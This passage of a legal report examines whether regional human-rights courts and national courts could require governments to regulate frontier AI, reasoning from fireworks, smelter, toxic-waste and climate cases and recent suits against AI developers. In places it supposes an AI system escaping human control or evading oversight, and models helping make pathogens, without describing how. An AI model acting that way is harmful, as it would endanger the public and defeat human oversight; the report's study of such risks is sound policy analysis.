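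The Court ordered Brazil to have qualified inspectors check fireworks workshops regularly, and to report on its progress within two years. Because the workers had no other way to earn a living, Brazil also had to create a development programme for the town. The Court awarded at least $110,000 in compensation to each survivor and to the relatives of each person who died. The order on inspections is the closest model for a remedy in an AI case, because the judges told Brazil to enforce its existing rules rather than designing new ones.

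### Lead in the air at La Oroya

In *Inhabitants of La Oroya v. Peru* (2023), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered a danger that had built up over decades from a smelter in La Oroya, a town of about 33,000 people in the Peruvian Andes. An American company opened the smelter in 1922. Peru nationalised it in 1974 and sold it in 1997 to Doe Run Peru, an affiliate of another American company.

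The state had extensive evidence of the pollution. In 1999 a health ministry study found that the air contained 17.5 times as much lead as the American quarterly standard allowed. In 2005 the ministry tested 788 children under six in the old part of the town, and 99.9% had more lead in their blood than the World Health Organization's recommended maximum. In 2007 a congressional commission called the situation an "imminent danger to human life and health".

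Peru had also approved a clean-up plan in 1997, with ten years to complete it. By 2004 the most expensive project, a sulphuric acid plant to reduce emissions, was 7.4% complete. The company said it could not finish on time for technical and financial reasons, and the government extended the deadline in 2006 and again in 2009. The plan expired in 2010 with the plant still unfinished. Peru's Constitutional Court had ordered the health ministry to act in 2006, but three years later the authorities had not fully complied.

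According to PILA's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights Rules Peru Violated Right to a Healthy* (2024), the Inter-American Court ruled against Peru because the state knew about the pollution and failed to protect residents, and held that states must prevent abuses by businesses through policy, regulation and prosecution. AIDA, an organisation that represented the victims, says the Court found that Peru violated several rights of all 80 victims, including the right to life with dignity, but violated the right to life itself for only two people.

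Many critics of AI regulation worry that a government could require safeguards by a certain date and then postpone the date whenever a developer said they were too expensive or not yet feasible, which would resemble the history of the clean-up plan. *La Oroya* suggests that having a plan would not protect a government that kept granting extensions while evidence of harm accumulated. But the children's blood tests proved actual exposure, and a claimant who feared a future AI system would have no comparable evidence.

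The Court also repeated that, in exceptional circumstances, it can find that a state violated the right to life of people who did not die. This "decent life" doctrine concerns access to conditions such as water, food, health care and a protected environment. It might help patients whose hospital has no reliable electricity, but it does not obviously cover someone in good living conditions who faces a small chance of a catastrophe.

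The Court ordered Peru to assess and clean up the contamination and provide free medical care. Inside Climate News' *International Court Issues First-Ever Decision Enforcing the Right to a Healthy Environment* notes that Peru had a year to report on its compliance, and that the Court cannot force compliance, though it can notify the General Assembly of the Organization of American States if a state disobeys.

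### Prevention and precaution in two advisory opinions

In its 2017 opinion on the environment, OC-23/17, the Inter-American Court concluded that the rights to life and personal integrity require states to prevent significant environmental damage. Before any accident, states must regulate and supervise activities that could cause such damage, require impact assessments and prepare contingency plans. They must also limit any damage that occurs. The Court considered damage significant if it might violate either right.

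OC-23/17 also requires states to take precautions when there are plausible indications that an activity could cause serious or irreversible environmental damage. It expressly connects this duty with the right to life, but the duty applies only to environmental damage. The opinion keeps the limit from *Pueblo Bello* for violations committed by private parties.

Chile and Colombia asked the Court for a second advisory opinion, this one on the climate emergency. In OC-32/25, published in July 2025, the Court required states to exercise "enhanced" due diligence because the risk is so grave and urgent. States must assess risks thoroughly, take ambitious preventive measures based on the best available science, monitor the results and supervise companies closely. They must also produce and publish climate information and counter disinformation. The Court treated access to the benefits of science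 as a right in itself.

In the opinion's boldest statement, the Court said that a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, prohibits human conduct that may irreversibly damage the balance of the ecosystem on which life depends. The Court had moved towards this position in *La Oroya*, where it called protecting the environment against "radical degradation" essential for humanity's survival. But the International Court of Justice did not recognise such a norm in its climate opinion later that month, so a claimant cannot safely treat the norm as settled law.

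### What carries over without the right to a healthy environment

*La Oroya* and OC-32/25 depend heavily on the right to a healthy environment, which the Inter-American Court finds in Article 26 of the American Convention. Verfassungsblog's *La Oroya and Inter-American Innovations on the Right to a Healthy Environment* (2024) describes *La Oroya* as the Court's first contentious case to set standards for this right without involving Indigenous peoples. The right protects communities and future generations as well as living individuals. An AI model that gives advice on pathogens does not pollute the air or water, so a claimant could not simply apply the collective and intergenerational duties that come with this right.

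The statement on irreversible harm does not easily apply to AI either, although it seems to describe human extinction. An engineered disease might kill huge numbers of people while leaving the rest of nature intact. A claimant could argue that a rule protecting the conditions for life must also protect human life itself. This argument is appealing, but no court has accepted it, and it would base a new duty on AI on a climate rule that is already disputed.

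The fireworks judgment is much easier to apply because its main findings rest on the rights to life and personal integrity. Several of the Court's decisions also support a duty that becomes stricter as the danger grows. The Court called for the highest possible level of supervision for explosives, a stricter process of due diligence for companies whose pollution seriously threatens children, and enhanced diligence for the climate. Its reason each time was the seriousness of the risk, which is not specific to the environment. It is reasonable to infer that frontier AI would also require close supervision once there was credible evidence that it could cause mass deaths.

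The duty to inform is also partly independent of environmental law. In *La Oroya*, the Court based access to state-held information on Article 13 of the American Convention, which protects freedom of expression. People can request such information without proving a direct interest, subject to legitimate restrictions. A resident who wanted to see a government's conclusions about a dangerous AI model would therefore have a stronger initial claim than under the European Convention.

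### Oil and toxic waste under the African Charter

The African Commission decided the leading African case, *SERAC v. Nigeria*, in 2001. A consortium of Nigeria's state oil company, the majority partner, and a Shell subsidiary had contaminated soil and water in Ogoniland, in the Niger Delta. Nigerian security forces had also attacked Ogoni villages and killed residents.

The African Commission cited *Velásquez Rodríguez* and held that governments must use legislation and effective enforcement to protect people from harmful acts by private parties. It found violations of the rights to life, health and a satisfactory environment, among others. It also said states should require impact studies before major industrial projects, allow independent scientific monitoring and inform communities exposed to hazardous activities.

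The finding on the right to life rested on killings by the security forces as well as on pollution, and the state was a partner in the oil business. This limits its value as a precedent for AI, because the case does not establish that failing to regulate a private company would have been enough on its own to violate the right.

In its General Comment No. 3 on the right to life (2015), the African Commission interpreted Article 4 of the Charter as protecting a dignified life. It said states are responsible for taking preventive steps to protect the environment and for responding to emergencies such as outbreaks of infectious disease. It also said that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force should remain under "meaningful human control". That passage, like the UN Committee's on autonomous weapons, does not cover civilian AI. But the passage on disease would help a claimant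 who wanted her government to prepare for an engineered pandemic.

The African Court's 2023 decision in *LIDHO v. Côte d'Ivoire* is closer to a claim about a private developer. In August 2006 the *Probo Koala*, a ship chartered by the trading company Trafigura, unloaded 528 cubic metres of toxic waste in Abidjan, and a local contractor dumped it around the city. Seventeen people died, according to official figures, and more than 100,000 sought medical treatment. The government later accepted 95 billion CFA francs from Trafigura and gave up legal action against it.

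The African Court held Côte d'Ivoire responsible for violating the right to life, even though private companies had brought in and dumped the hazardous waste. It also found violations of the rights to health, information, a satisfactory environment and an effective remedy. The Court ordered Côte d'Ivoire to set up a compensation fund, investigate the dumping and reform its laws on hazardous waste and corporate liability.

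The judgment suggests that a government could not meet its duties after an AI disaster by negotiating a payment from the developer and dropping the matter. It is less useful as a guide to preventing a disaster, because treaties already required Côte d'Ivoire to control hazardous waste. One of them, the Bamako Convention, banned importing such waste into Africa, while no treaty specifies which AI models states must keep out.

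The African Court may soon say more about preventing future harm. In May 2025 the Pan African Lawyers Union asked it for an advisory opinion on states' duties over climate change. The Court had not issued one by the end of that year, so a claimant would need to check whether it has since done so before relying on the African case law.

### How the three systems compare

The table summarises where the case law on hazardous activities differs. The applications to AI discussed below it are inferences.

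| Question | European Court | Inter-American system | African system |
|---|---|---|---|
| How near must the danger be? | Real and imminent risk to life | Significant risk for the duty to supervise; real and immediate risk for specific threats from private parties | No settled test; the leading cases followed serious harm |
| Precaution | Applied under the right to life to known pollution with uncertain effects | Linked to the right to life, but only for environmental damage | Little developed under the right to life |
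| Collective claims | Associations can sue for their members only over climate change | Any person or organisation may petition, but the Commission must normally name the victims | Organisations may complain in the public interest, though few states let them go directly to the Court |
| Remedies | Mainly a finding of violation and compensation, sometimes with general measures | Detailed orders on inspection, health care and policy | The Commission recommends; the Court can order compensation and law reform |

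The African rules on collective claims would suit the loss-of-control case best. In *SERAC*, the African Commission praised the *actio popularis*, which the European Convention excludes, and did not require the complainants to be Ogoni. An organisation could therefore complain about a danger that threatens everyone equally. It would still have to prove that the danger was real and that the state had failed in its duty.

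In the Inter-American system, an organisation can file a petition but cannot take the place of the victims, who must normally be named. The Court has relaxed the naming rule in cases of mass or collective violations, as it did for some relatives in the fireworks case. This helps when records are missing after a disaster, but it does not establish that the whole population can be victims of a disaster that has not happened.

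A claimant in the Americas has one procedure for acting earlier. The Inter-American Commission can request precautionary measures in serious and urgent situations, and it did so for residents of La Oroya long before the Court's judgment. In the hospital case, the Commission might ask a government to secure backup power once there was evidence of an imminent attack. A claimant would find it much harder to show urgency for a loss of control at an unknown date.

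These advantages are little direct help against the states that host the largest AI developers, because neither regional court can hear a case against the United States, China or the United Kingdom. Cases can be brought against African states in the African system, but none hosts a leading frontier developer. In 2020, while the toxic waste case was pending, Côte d'Ivoire withdrew its permission for individuals and organisations to sue it directly. A more likely defendant is a state such as Brazil, in a case about dangerous uses of a foreign model on its territory or about its failure to prepare its hospitals.

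## Could a national court order a government to regulate AI?

A claimant normally has to go through her own country's courts before a regional court will hear her, and she may have a better chance in the national courts. Some national courts admit claimants whom the European Court of Human Rights would turn away, and they can order a government to act by a set date. Dutch and German judges have done this in climate cases, though their reasoning was quite different. The Dutch courts set a minimum emissions cut that the government had to meet, while the German Constitutional Court objected that parliament had put off the hardest cuts.

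### How the Dutch courts arrived at 25%

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, asked the courts to make the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 40%, or at least 25%, from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. It won in 2015 and again on appeal in 2018, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld the order for a 25% cut. Urgenda could not have taken the case to the European Court of Human Rights because it was not itself a victim, but Dutch law let it sue on behalf of the country's residents.

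The Supreme Court first had to establish that Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention cover climate change. It interpreted a "real and immediate risk" as a genuine risk that directly threatens people, even if the harm comes only in the long term, and it held that both articles protect the population as a whole. Once such a risk exists, a state must act, though it can choose how. Drawing on the precautionary principle, the Court held that a sufficiently genuine possibility of the danger was enough to trigger this duty.

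It then held that each country must do "its part", relying on the UN climate treaty and on the principle that states must not harm one another. The Court rejected the government's argument that Dutch emissions were too small to matter, reasoning that every cut leaves more room in the world's remaining carbon budget.

The Court accepted that the size of the Dutch share was in principle a political question, but held that judges can check whether a state has fallen below the clear lower limit of its share. They can find that limit in a broad international consensus, even if no binding treaty contains it. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published a scenario for keeping warming to 2°C in which developed countries cut emissions by 25 to 40% by 2020. Climate conferences in Cancún, Durban, Doha and elsewhere endorsed that range. The Court used the bottom of the range, 25%,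 as the lower limit for the Netherlands, and stressed that judges may identify such a limit only in clear-cut cases.

The government's record also counted against it. It aimed for a 30% cut until 2011, and in 2009 it considered a cut of 25 to 40% necessary for a credible path. It then lowered its target to 20%, as part of an EU goal, without giving a scientific reason. It said it could catch up after 2020 but did not explain how. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* now lists the order as implemented.

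### The German argument about future freedom

*Neubauer v. Germany* (2021) concerned a 2019 climate act that required Germany to cut emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. The act left the targets for later years to a government plan due in 2025. The complainants, some of them very young, argued that this was too little to protect their lives.

The Federal Constitutional Court rejected that claim. It agreed that the duty to protect life covers climate change and can extend to future generations, although people not yet born cannot enforce it. But it finds a breach only if the state has taken no precautions, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the necessary protection. It would have been completely inadequate for Germany to do nothing to limit climate change and only adapt to its effects. But Germany had committed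 itself to greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050, and the Court thought that adaptation might deal with the remaining risks to health.

The complainants won with an argument about freedom, which the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) summarises. It has five steps:

1. The German constitution obliges the state to stop global warming, so the country can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide.
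2. Carbon dioxide mostly stays in the atmosphere, so emissions before 2030 irreversibly use up part of that amount.
3. Almost everything people do causes some emissions. When little of the budget remains, the constitution itself will require the state to restrict nearly every kind of freedom.
4. By allowing generous emissions until 2030, the act already affects this later freedom, and the state must justify that effect while it can still change course.
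5. The burden must be proportionate over time. One generation may not use up most of the budget and leave the next to make drastic cuts.

The Court called the fourth step an "advance interference-like effect". Minnerop writes in *The ‘Advance Interference-Like Effect’ of Climate Targets* that the decision revolutionised the traditional German concept of interference with a right. The judges could not tell whether the later restrictions would be unacceptable, but they considered the risk serious enough to require a plan. They gave parliament until the end of 2022 to regulate how the targets would develop after 2030. Parliament responded with an amended act that requires a 65% cut by 2030 and has been in effect since August 2021, according to University College Cork's *Neubauer et al v Germany*.

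The Court also granted the complainants standing, although the future restrictions would affect virtually everyone then living in Germany. At the European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, a danger shared by everybody counts heavily against an individual claimant.

### Missing targets in South Korea and late protection on Bonaire

In August 2024 the South Korean Constitutional Court considered a similar gap in the country's climate act, which set a target for 2030 and a goal of carbon neutrality by 2050 but no figures for the years between. The judges unanimously held that this violated the constitutional right to a healthy environment, because the state had failed to provide even the minimum protection and had shifted an excessive burden to the future. They did not strike down the 2030 target, but gave parliament until the end of February 2026 to amend the act. The Korean court found a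 breach of the state's duty to protect, while the German court had found none on much the same facts.

The most recent Dutch decision concerns Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands. Greenpeace and eight residents sued the state, and the Hague District Court ruled largely in their favour on 28 January 2026. Jones Day's *Hague District Court Rules the State of the Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute* (2026) reports that the court found a breach of Article 8, partly because Dutch policy had no absolute targets for cutting emissions. A summary on the legal news site Mondaq adds that the state was late in protecting the island, and that before 2023 it had neither informed the residents adequately nor involved them in its decisions.

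The court also held that the state had discriminated against Bonaire's inhabitants. According to the declarations quoted in ELAW's *Trailblazing Bonaire Climate Case*, the state had, without adequate justification, treated them differently from people in the European Netherlands when it took adaptation measures.

The court gave the state eighteen months to put absolute emission targets into national law and to disclose how much the country may still emit. The targets must cover the whole economy, with interim targets up to 2050, but the court prescribed no figures, according to Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights of* (2026). The state must also draw up and implement an adaptation plan that covers Bonaire by 2030. Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026) describes this remedy as procedural and oriented towards dialogue.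 The government announced an appeal in April 2026, and Mondaq does not expect a ruling before the end of 2027.

Bonaire is a weaker precedent than Urgenda because it comes from a lower court, is under appeal and rests on Article 8 instead of the right to life. But it shows that a judge can order a government to set a target without telling it what number to choose, which could be useful where scientists cannot supply one.

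### What could replace the 25% in a claim about AI?

A Dutch claimant could reuse much of Urgenda's reasoning in a case about AI, arguing that a danger to the whole population can be "immediate" without being close in time, and that the state must act on a genuine possibility of harm. The first argument is less secure than it was in 2019, because the European Court of Human Rights has since required physical proximity and closeness in time before Article 2 applies to a dangerous activity, and Dutch courts must follow its interpretation of the Convention.

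A claimant would also have to prove that the danger exists. Urgenda did not have to, because the Dutch government accepted that climate change endangered lives and disputed only what the law required it to do. A government would probably contest the danger of losing control of AI, and disagreement among experts would make it hard to call the case clear-cut.

The biggest gap is that governments have not agreed on a minimum standard. They came closest in Seoul in May 2024, when 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds at which an AI model would pose severe risks unless developers took precautions. Their examples of such risks included models helping people make biological weapons and models evading human oversight. But the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without any thresholds. The Seoul statement is good evidence that governments wanted a minimum standard,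 but it does little to show what that standard should be.

A court could instead look at what existing laws have in common. The EU, California and New York all require developers of the most capable models to plan for severe risks and report serious incidents. South Korea's AI act, in force since January 2026, also requires risk management for models trained with very large amounts of computation. From these rules a court might infer that a government must at least:

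- know which developers on its territory are building such models;
- make them assess the risk of mass death;
- learn promptly of serious incidents;
- have the power to stop a release that its experts consider too dangerous.

The last item goes beyond the American laws and would be the hardest to justify. Even the others have the support of only a handful of legislatures, whereas virtually every country had endorsed the range that the Dutch judges used. A court that wanted clear evidence of consensus could reasonably find it lacking here. No agreement comes close to limiting how capable a model may be, so a claimant who asked for such a limit would almost certainly lose.

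A claimant has a simpler argument against a government that has no AI rules. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands thought it clear that the state could not "do nothing at all" about climate change, whatever its exact share. Once a court accepts that an AI danger is real, it could apply the same reasoning without an internationally agreed figure. It could then follow the Bonaire model and order the government to adopt limits and a timetable by a certain date, while leaving parliament to decide what the limits are.

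A government's earlier promises could also help a claimant. Suppose a ministry announces on its scientists' advice that developers will need independent safety tests from 2027, then drops the plan after companies complain about the cost. The claimant could ask for the scientific reason, as Urgenda did when the Dutch government abandoned its 30% emissions reduction target. The government would have to give a reason, and it might have a good one, for example that the tests had proved unreliable.

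It would be easier for a court to order a government to protect people against the effects of AI than to control the technology. Bonaire suggests that there could be a claim in the hospital case if a government has helped hospitals in one region withstand cyberattacks but left those in another years behind. The claimant could compare the two regions without proving how likely an attack by an AI agent is.

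Some European courts cannot give such an order. In the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the Human Rights Act lets people challenge public authorities that violate Convention rights, but the Act expressly excludes failures to introduce or pass a bill. A claimant could therefore challenge how an existing regulator used its powers, but not the lack of a law on AI.

### Would delay on AI cost people their freedom later?

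The protective part of *Neubauer* would help against a government that had done nothing, because taking no precautions at all is one of the grounds on which German courts can find a breach. It would help little against Germany itself, which applies the EU's AI Act. The German judges' view of adaptation would apply well to loss of control, because a plan that dealt only with the aftermath would be completely inadequate if nobody could regain control of the system.

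The argument about freedom is more original, and at first it seems to suit AI. If the state lets developers do as they like now, it may have to impose much harsher restrictions later. This is most plausible in the pathogen case. If a model that anyone can download gave real help with making a pathogen, the state would have to control the other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA, and might also monitor what people do on their own computers. These restrictions would fall on biologists and ordinary computer users.

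Dependence on AI could have a similar effect. The German complainants feared an "emergency stop" to emissions. If hospitals, banks and power companies came to rely on an AI system that later proved dangerous, switching it off would restrict people far more than early safety rules would have.

But the German Court based its prediction on a carbon budget, and AI has no equivalent. Better vaccines or DNA screening might make an available AI model much less dangerous, so the state might never need the harsh restrictions. A claimant would have to show that these defences are unlikely to arrive in time. They might be able to show this for a particular model, but hardly for AI development as a whole.

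The legal basis for later restrictions on AI is also less certain. Germany's constitution contains a specific duty to protect the natural foundations of life, which the Court interpreted as requiring climate neutrality. The constitution has no equivalent duty for AI. The claimant could rely on the duty to protect life, which the Court also mentioned as a reason for limiting emissions. But that duty leaves parliament wide discretion, so it is harder to predict that the constitution will one day require a particular restriction.

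A claimant would also need a law to challenge. The German Court traced the threat to future freedom to provisions that set annual emission limits. Where a state has no AI law, developers are free to act, and a judge may see no measure that interferes with anyone's later freedom. The German Court could review the climate act because EU law did not fully determine its content. Such a review would be harder where the EU's AI Act applies, because it is an EU regulation that leaves national parliaments much less room.

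Loss of control fits this reasoning worst, although the loss of freedom would be irreversible. *Neubauer* protects people from restrictions that their own state will have to impose. If an AI system escaped control, the system would cause the loss rather than the state, so the claim would again be that the state had failed to protect people from a danger. The freedom argument would apply only to what a government did to prevent the escape, such as seizing computers or shutting down data centres.

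The German and Korean decisions are probably most useful for arguments about planning. Both courts objected that a law did not plan far enough ahead. A claimant could make the same complaint about an AI act that sets safeguards for today's models but none for the more capable ones that developers have announced. This claim would be modest and would work only in a state that had already begun to regulate AI.

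### Why American claimants have no equivalent

None of this helps much in the United States, whose constitution mainly limits what governments may do to people. The leading case is *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). Officials in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son, Joshua DeShaney. A caseworker noted suspicious injuries but left the boy with his father. In 1984 the father beat Joshua into a coma and left him with severe brain damage.

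The US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the county had not violated the constitution. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive anyone of life or liberty without due process of law, and the Court did not read this as a duty to protect people from private violence. Even clear warnings created no duty, whereas the family in the British case, *Osman*, lost because the police had too little warning. A claimant can hardly argue that a state must protect the public from an AI developer if it need not protect one child whom its officials are visiting.

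There are two exceptions. A state must protect people it holds in custody, which is irrelevant here. Many lower courts also hold a state responsible if its officials created the danger or made it worse. A claimant might argue that the government did so by financing a developer or blocking safety rules. But the federal appeals court that covers California requires a danger specific to the victim, so a claim based on a threat to all of humanity would fail there. In *Sinclair v. City of Seattle* (2023), the court rejected a claim over a killing in a zone that the police had abandoned to protesters, because everyone who entered the zone faced the same danger.

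Young Americans have tried to get around these limits in climate cases. In *Juliana v. United States*, a trial judge accepted in 2016 that they might have a constitutional right to a climate capable of sustaining human life. An appeals court ended the case because it thought judges could not provide the remedy, and it did not decide whether the right existed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2025. That October, a federal judge in Montana dismissed a later case, *Lighthiser v. Trump*, which challenged orders promoting fossil fuels. Claimants have had more success under state constitutions. In *Held v. Montana* (2024), Montana's highest court ruled for young people who relied on the state's guarantee of a clean and healthful environment, but that wording does not obviously cover an AI model.

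### Suing the companies instead

Americans who want a court to restrain AI development have therefore sued the developers. They rely on laws about consumers, products and public nuisance, so they do not have to show that any government failed in a duty. The table draws on *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division seeking* in the Hindustan Times and on Associated Press reporting published by Boston 25 News.

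| Claimants | Defendants | Complaint | Order they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen and three other nonprofits (San Francisco, 12 November 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division | Unfair business practices that create a public nuisance | A halt to developing or deploying new AI models |
| Florida (June 2026) | OpenAI | Misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children | No new models without outside oversight; request filed in September and still pending |
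| Eight states (October 2026) | OpenAI | ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others | Penalties, and no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values |

These claims avoid some of the worst obstacles in human rights law. A state's attorney general can sue on the public's behalf without being a victim. Private claimants under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm the models could cause. Public nuisance law also suits a widely shared danger because it covers harm to a community.

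The nonprofits can quote the defendants' own leaders. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Such statements make it hard for a company to dismiss the fear as absurd, but they are opinions about the future. American courts generally want strong evidence that harm is likely before they stop a nuisance that has not yet happened. The claimants' evidence of past cyberattacks is firmer, but it better supports an order to prevent further attacks than one to halt all new models.

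Florida's request for outside oversight is easier to grant because it would let development continue. OpenAI has answered that it paused training its most capable models and will not resume until it has more safeguards. A judge might think this makes an order unnecessary, though a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

A victory in any of these cases would bind only the companies named in it. Competitors could continue as before, and no government would gain a duty to supervise them. But the defendants may have to hand over internal test results and safety assessments during the proceedings. If those documents became public, a claimant elsewhere could use them to show what her own government ought to have known.

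## Is this a matter for courts or for parliaments?

A government sued over AI will probably argue that the question belongs in parliament, even if the claimant has standing and good evidence. That argument usually combines four objections: elected bodies should decide how much risk to accept, judges cannot assess the technology, one country's court cannot solve a global problem, and governments will ignore the order. Courts have addressed all four in climate cases, and some of their answers apply better to AI than others.

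### Who decides how much risk to accept?

No scientific fact settles how much danger a society should tolerate in return for new medicines or a stronger economy. Voters can remove a parliament that gets the balance wrong, but not a panel of judges. A parliament can also compare AI with other dangers that compete for the same money, whereas a court considers only the danger in the case before it. If the court bases its ruling on a human rights treaty, a later parliament cannot simply undo the ruling by passing a new law.

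The Dutch government raised this objection before the Supreme Court in *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019). It argued that ordering a 25% cut in emissions amounted to ordering legislation, which Dutch courts may not do, and that the necessary choices were political. The Court explained that courts may not order legislation because parliament alone should decide whether a law with particular content is desirable, and because such a law would bind people who took no part in the case. Neither reason applies when a court sets a goal and leaves the state to choose the measures. A court may also declare that the absence of a law is unlawful. The government pointed out that many possible measures would need new laws, but the Court answered that the state would still decide the content of those laws.

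The distinction is useful, but it leaves parliament less freedom than the Court suggested, because requiring a 25% cut already settles much of the political argument about how fast to act. The Court could defend the figure because the government accepted the danger and had once aimed for a deeper cut.

In the Bonaire case, the Hague District Court (2026) set a deadline for new targets but did not specify the figures. It cited the European Court of Human Rights' statement in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that judges cannot replace the legislature and the government, but that "democracy cannot be reduced to the will of the majority" in disregard of the rule of law. Mondaq reports that the only limit the Hague court saw on its order was that it could not tell the state to enact specific, generally applicable legislation.

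Rulings against governments are no longer unusual in climate law. *Global Trends in Climate Change Litigation* (Setzer, Higham and Chan, 2026) counted 215 climate cases filed against governments since 2015 that had reached a country's highest court. More than half of the decisions favoured climate action.

A court would follow the Bonaire model if it ordered a government to adopt, by a set date, binding limits on the help AI models may give with pathogens. If it ordered a ban on training above a certain amount of computation, it would be dictating the content of a law. To order a result, as in *Urgenda*, a court would need one that can be measured. Officials can count tonnes of carbon dioxide, but nobody could verify that a government had cut the risk of losing control of AI by a quarter.

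The democratic objection is strongest when a parliament has examined the evidence on frontier AI and voted against regulating it, and weakest when it has never discussed the subject. Even a vote is not a complete defence, since the European Court ruled against Switzerland three years after Swiss voters rejected a climate law.

### Can judges assess the technology?

Judges may have no standard for telling an adequate AI safety plan from an inadequate one. This is a more serious problem than their unfamiliarity with AI, since they already hear cases about surgery and collapsed bridges with the help of experts. But experts disagree about the danger of AI, the evidence changes every few months, and a court that ordered a plan might have to supervise it for years.

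This problem decided *Juliana v. United States*. The 21 young claimants wanted the federal government to prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and remove excess carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. In 2020 the appeals court accepted that climate change had harmed at least some of them, but held by two votes to one that federal judges had no power to order or supervise such a plan. The majority reasoned that the plan would involve many complex policy decisions, and that judges would have to assess it for decades without a legal standard. It also thought that merely declaring the claimants' rights would not reduce their injuries.

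Judge Josephine Staton dissented. She compared the government to one that shuts down its only defences as an asteroid approaches, and pointed out that American judges had supervised the desegregation of schools. The desegregation example answers the point about long supervision well. But judges could at least see whether black and white children attended the same school, and there is no equally simple way to check whether an AI system will stay under human control.

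Dutch judges faced a similar difficulty when the environmental group Milieudefensie asked them to order Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. The group's claim about emissions outside Shell's own operations, such as those from customers burning its fuel, failed on appeal. According to Verfassungsblog, uncertainty about the right target was crucial to that outcome.

The Bonaire court avoided the difficulty by testing the government's reasons instead of calculating a target. For example, it faulted the state for not explaining why Dutch emissions per person could fairly remain well above the global average carbon budget per person. Verfassungsblog criticises the court for treating decisions of climate conferences almost like treaty provisions, so the method does not prevent legal mistakes.

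A judge could examine AI policy in the same way, for example by asking why a country's rules exempt models that a company uses only internally. She would not have to decide whether a particular safety technique works. If the government gave a detailed and plausible answer, going further would require her to choose between experts, so she should probably defer to the government.

### Would one country's order make a difference?

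A court in one country cannot stop developers elsewhere. If its order only moves the work abroad, the public loses jobs and influence over the technology but remains in just as much danger.

Courts in climate cases have rejected the equivalent argument that one country's emissions are too small to matter. The Dutch Supreme Court thought that all countries were most likely to contribute if courts could hold each one to its share. It cited UN legal experts' example of several states polluting the same river, in which each state is responsible for its own conduct. Judges in The Hague later dismissed the same argument in the Bonaire case.

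The comparison with the river fits AI models that anyone can download better than it fits loss of control, which a single laboratory could cause. A court could still apply the Dutch reasoning about incentives, since each government that hosts a leading developer might excuse itself by pointing to the others. But the court would have no equivalent of the climate treaties to rely on.

### The Hawaii suit against OpenAI

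An American judge considered some of these objections in a case about AI. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and academic in Hawaii, writes in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he had spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to create an AI safety office. In May 2025 he sued OpenAI, asking a federal court to keep its products out of Hawaii until the company put adequate safety measures in place. His claims included public nuisance and product liability, but none were based on human rights.

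OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. Under that American doctrine, courts decline cases that the constitution leaves to the elected branches or for which they have no legal standard. Hunt answered in his article that he was not comfortable leaving the matter to politicians who had done nothing. He also argued in court that states could regulate AI because the Senate had dropped a proposal to ban them from doing so for ten years, according to MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

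The US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) on 17 September without deciding whether AI regulation is a political question. The judge held that Hunt lacked standing, and quoted a California judge who had told the claimants in another suit against OpenAI that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". Hunt's complaint described what AI "could" or "may" do to jobs, tourism and Hawaiian culture, but did not show that he would suffer more than other residents. She also found that his expertise gave him no personal stake.

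The judge also thought an order against OpenAI would not remove the danger, because other companies with comparable systems could continue to operate in Hawaii. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the US Supreme Court let a state challenge the government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases even though the effect of regulation on global warming was uncertain. The judge distinguished that case because Congress had given claimants a procedural right to bring it. Her reasoning suggests that a legislature can create such a right if it wants courts to oversee AI regulation.

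The judge let Hunt amend most of his claims, and he did. On 9 October 2025 she ordered OpenAI to respond to his new request for an injunction, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reports that the company again argued that the harms lay in the future and that an order limited to Hawaii would not prevent them. No final ruling appears to have been reported.

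The dismissal therefore does not support the view that AI regulation is a political question. OpenAI's argument is fairly strong against a request to keep all its products out of a state, because a judge would have to decide what safety measures are enough, but it is weak against an ordinary claim that a defective product injured someone, which courts routinely decide. The ruling is also a poor guide to a case about mass deaths, because the specific harms in the complaint were mostly economic and cultural.

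### What followed the Swiss climate judgment

If governments ignore rulings on AI, the rulings protect nobody and may weaken the courts' authority in other cases. Switzerland's response to *KlimaSeniorinnen* gives this objection some force.

In June 2024, two months after the judgment, both houses of the Swiss parliament adopted declarations accusing the European Court of judicial activism and saying that Switzerland saw no need to do more. That August the Federal Council, the Swiss government, said that the country's climate policy met the Court's requirements. The Committee of Ministers, through which the Council of Europe's member states supervise compliance with judgments, kept the case open.

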